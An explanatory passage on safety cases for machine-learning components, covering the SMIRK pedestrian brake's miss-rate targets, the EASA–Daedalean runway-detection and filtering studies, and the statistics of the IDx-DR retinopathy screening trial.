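
For a research system, the SMIRK brake has unusually explicit requirements. It may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of single images, and in two or more images in at most 1% of five-image sequences. If misses were independent from one image to the next, the sequence requirement would be stricter, because a classifier with a 7% miss rate would miss a pedestrian in two or more images in 4.2% of sequences. Meeting the 1% limit would require a miss rate of about 3%.

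A target of one bad sequence in 100 is about what the illustrative risk budget allows for a classifier with an independent radar, but it is far too lenient for a classifier that works alone. The score threshold is based on 27,843 validation images from a simulator, so the safety case supports a claim only about the simulated world. It also excludes deliberate attacks.

**The landing-guidance study**, the first of two joint projects by EASA and Daedalean, ran from July 2019 to March 2020. A neural network looked for the runway in camera images to help guide an aircraft to it. According to Cima and colleagues, the partners used this example to work out how a safety assessment could include guarantees about a network's performance on new data, together with run-time monitoring and filtering. The main results were this approach and a development process for learned components, not an approval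 of the system.

Filtering matters because a landing system can use several images instead of trusting one. If 1 image in 100 is wrong and errors are independent, the probability of five wrong images in a row is one in ten billion. On a real approach, the camera keeps seeing the same runway in the same light, so errors come in runs, and that probability could be anywhere up to 1 in 100. An assessor has to find out how errors cluster before counting on the filter to reduce risk. The second project examined filtering in more detail, for a system that detects other aircraft. Its safety chapter covers unfamiliar inputs, assurance levels, tracking and uncertainty, but has no section on deliberate attacks.

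**IDx-DR** examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first device that the FDA authorised to make such a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. The same year, Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial meant to support its authorisation. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's answers with those of an independent reading centre that used more detailed images.

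| | Goal set beforehand | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (diseased patients detected) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (healthy patients cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The specificity result is clear, but the sensitivity result is less so. Only 198 of the 819 patients in the analysis had the disease at the level the system looks for, and the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%. The trial therefore doesn't show with 95% confidence that the system finds at least 85% of cases. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, the trial would have needed roughly 600 patients with the disease to show this, three times as many as it had.

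IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft control system. That miss rate can be acceptable in a clinic because IDx-DR only refers patients to a specialist or asks them to return in a year, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later screening to catch some of the missed cases. Without it, many patients would realistically get no eye examination. IDx-DR also abstains when it can't grade a patient's photographs, as happened with about 4% of patients, and a clinic can refer them to a specialist.

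The trial measured how the system performs on photographs that clinic staff took in good faith. It included no adversarial examples, so its confidence intervals do not apply to photographs that someone has altered.
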